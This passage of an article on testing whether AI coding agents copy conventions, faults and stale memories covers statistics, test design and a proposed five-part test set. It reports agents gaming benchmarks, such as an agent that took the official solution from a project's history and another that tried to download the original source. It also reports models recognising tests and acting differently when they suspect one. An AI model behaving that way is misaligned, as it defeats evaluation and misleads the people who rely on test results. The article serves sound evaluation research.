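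If an agent copies every sound example, *z*(*H*) is infinite. The usual correction is to replace each rate with (count + 0.5) / (trials + 1). *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses it in a study of whether people can recognise AI teammates. With 15 runs of each kind, the correction limits *d*′ to about 3.7. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that when every model has a perfect hit rate, differences in *d*′ reflect only false alarms. The sound examples should therefore include some that an agent might reasonably hesitate over, such as prices stored in cents.

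The values of *d*′ and *c* also depend on the test. Obvious faults raise *d*′ for every agent, and Dong and colleagues point out that *c* from one benchmark isn't comparable with *c* from another. Both measures are best used to compare agents or prompts on the same tasks.

### How many runs are enough

Even the 15 runs per version that Zhu and colleagues used leave the true adoption rate quite uncertain. If an agent adopts 21.8% of the time, there is still a 2.5% chance of seeing no adoptions in 15 runs, since (1 − 0.218)¹⁵ = 0.025. The usual two-sided 95% interval for zero adoptions therefore runs from 0% to about 22%. By the same calculation, 15 adoptions out of 15 are compatible with a true rate as low as 78%.

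A tester needs 72 runs without a copied fault to put the upper limit on an agent's rate of copying faults at 5%, and 368 to put it at 1%. The tester needs about 290 runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one that copies 30% of faults and one that copies 20%.

The per-agent web figures are uncertain for the same reason. Each condition had 288 runs, three for each of 96 tasks. If about half succeed, chance alone could move the difference between two conditions by up to 8 points either way. Comparing results on the same tasks narrows that range, but probably not enough to be sure that GLM 5.3 loses more than GPT-5.6 Sol. The gaps of 25 to 49 points in the C and C++ programs are much less likely to be due to chance.

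Repeating one task also shows only how the agent behaves on that task, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. For the same money, running 24 different tasks three times each is more informative than running one task 72 times. But runs of the same task tend to have similar results, so the formula for 72 independent runs understates the uncertainty.

### Other ways to get a wrong answer

An example's position can matter as much as its content. In the main experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the same file always held the first example of the less common style, so adding examples also changed which files had them. They tested placement in separate trials and also ran a control that changed only the order in which the program loaded its files. A tester who can't run all of these tests should at least rotate the example between files.

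An instruction to follow existing conventions makes agents copy more, so results with and without it should go in separate columns. The main comparison should use requests without the instruction.

Another problem with tests built from public code is that the agent may know the answer or find it online. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.8 had to add a feature to OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The agent downloaded the public project, searched its history for the official change and took the finished files. In Sun and colleagues' C and C++ tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to fetch the original source in half of its runs, and failed only because the researchers had switched off network access. Even without network access, a model may remember the code from training, so newly written projects are safer for the most important tests.

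Scoring an agent's messages usually takes a language model as judge, and judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly sees a warning in 4% of messages, an agent that never warns anybody will appear to do so 4% of the time. Sun and colleagues used two judges from different companies and reported the average. A tester can also test the scoring on work whose quality is already known. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* did this with 455 changes written for the purpose, some of which deliberately broke a norm. The checks rejected none of the good work and caught 302 of 341 violations. All 39 misses involved misleading documentation, because the check covered only whether the documentation had changed, not whether the new text was true.

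Finally, an agent may realise that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026). Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

It is less clear how much an agent's behaviour changes when it suspects it is being tested. *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning mentioned a test and in 39% of the others. The two groups of episodes may also have differed in other ways. In one episode, a model wrote that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in a simulated test, then poured the liquid anyway. *A Calibrated Instrument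 for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as usual, but it also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

In a copying test, an agent may check `read_title` carefully because the project looks like a trap. A tester can make this less likely by using projects of realistic size, with ordinary file names and mostly sound code. The tester can also compare the results with a sample of the agent's real work.

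### A compact test set

Five kinds of test would cover most of the decisions an agent faces when it finds an example. These use the library's programs, but each kind needs a couple of dozen different tasks.

| Test | What changes between versions | Right behaviour | Scoring rule | What the agent should tell the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | Old endpoints use `dueDate`, use `due_date`, or are absent | Match the style that is there | Tests accept both styles, and a script reads the field names | Nothing, unless the old styles are mixed |
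| Fault | `read_title` has a length check, lacks one, or is absent | Keep the argument order and the 0, and limit the length | Send an ordinary and a 500-byte message, and score them separately | That `read_title` lacks a check, but only if it does |
| Fit | The example serves librarians, serves members, or is absent | Set access by who will use the new endpoint | Log in as each kind of user and ask for someone else's reservation | Why access differs from the example, if it does |
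| Stale memory | The limit in the mailing record is current, is out of date, or there is no record | Recalculate with the current limit | The start time is right to the minute | That the limit has changed since the record |
| Explicit instruction | Old endpoints use `dueDate`, and the request asks for `due_date` or doesn't mention style | Follow the request in the new code and leave the old code alone | A script reads the new field names and looks for changes to old files | That the new endpoint differs from the old ones, as requested |

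Zhu and colleagues have already built something close to the convention test, though they don't score whether the agent reported a mixture of styles. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* covers a wider range of project norms, but it varies the guidance the agent receives and leaves the surrounding code unchanged. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) tests written contribution rules, and includes a rule only if it is mandatory, governs what the agent does, and names something a checker can open. Those criteria are a good standard for scoring, but an agent could pass the test without having to learn from an example.

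The paired projects of Sun and colleagues are the obvious starting point for testing how an agent handles faults in an example. They counted warnings only where the agent's code was vulnerable, so the test also needs the sound version of `read_title` to catch an agent that warns about everything.

The fit test needs an example that is right for one task and wrong for another. Dong and colleagues pair each of two tools with each of two situations. A humidifier helps a very dry room and harms a dangerously wet one, and a dehumidifier does the reverse, so always choosing the same tool gives a wrong answer in one of the rooms. The same test for the library would pair each of two examples with each of two new endpoints, one for librarians and one for members. One example lets any logged-in librarian see every loan, and the other shows members only their own. An agent that always copies the stricter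 example would lock librarians out of the reservations they have to manage.

Other researchers have built tests of fit for agents with memories. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) includes 60 pairs of tasks that look alike although a condition has changed, and sensibly counts a retrieved record as harmful only if the agent uses it. In one group of simulated science tasks in *STRATA* (2026), a memory system retrieved the procedure for a similar task with the opposite goal. The agent followed it and scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, on a task that an agent with no memory solved. Both papers study an agent's own past experience, so neither shows what happens with code or documents that somebody else wrote.

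In the stale-memory test, a wrong answer can show what the agent copied. In the mailing job described earlier, the right start time is 8:00. An agent that starts at 8:24 has used the old limit, one that starts at 8:30 has assumed one message per notice, and one that starts at 8:42 has done both. A tester should choose numbers for other tasks so that each likely mistake gives a different result.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle outdated memories in 400 scenarios. In one, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg and then asks for help with the commute. The best model answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. The scenarios concern facts about a person rather than records of how a job was done, but the same method works for both. The first type of question asks directly whether the old fact still holds, the second wrongly assumes it does, and the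 third sets a task that depends on it without any hint. The third is closest to an agent's ordinary work. *PACMI* (2026) offers a useful scoring rule that penalises an answer for presenting an outdated memory as current but not for mentioning it as history. For example, the mailing agent shouldn't lose points for writing that the limit used to be 100.

To test whether an agent follows an explicit instruction when examples contradict it, a tester can start with the conversations that Camassa and Shiller wrote. However, the contrary examples in those conversations are replies attributed to the model, whereas an agent usually finds such examples in files. The tester should also vary where the instruction appears, because *Position, Role or Label?* found that models tend to follow the later of two conflicting instructions.

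The agent's message to the user needs its own score in all five tests, because an agent can do the work correctly and still fail to mention a known gap. The tester knows which versions contain a problem, so the score can consist of the share of real problems the agent names and the share of sound versions in which it reports a problem.

Averaging the five results into one number would be a mistake, because agents with different problems could easily get the same average. An agent that copies everything will do well on conventions and badly on faults and stale records. An agent that ignores examples will fail many of the convention tests and do about as well on faults as it does with no example. The first agent needs to check what it copies, and the second needs to read the surrounding code.
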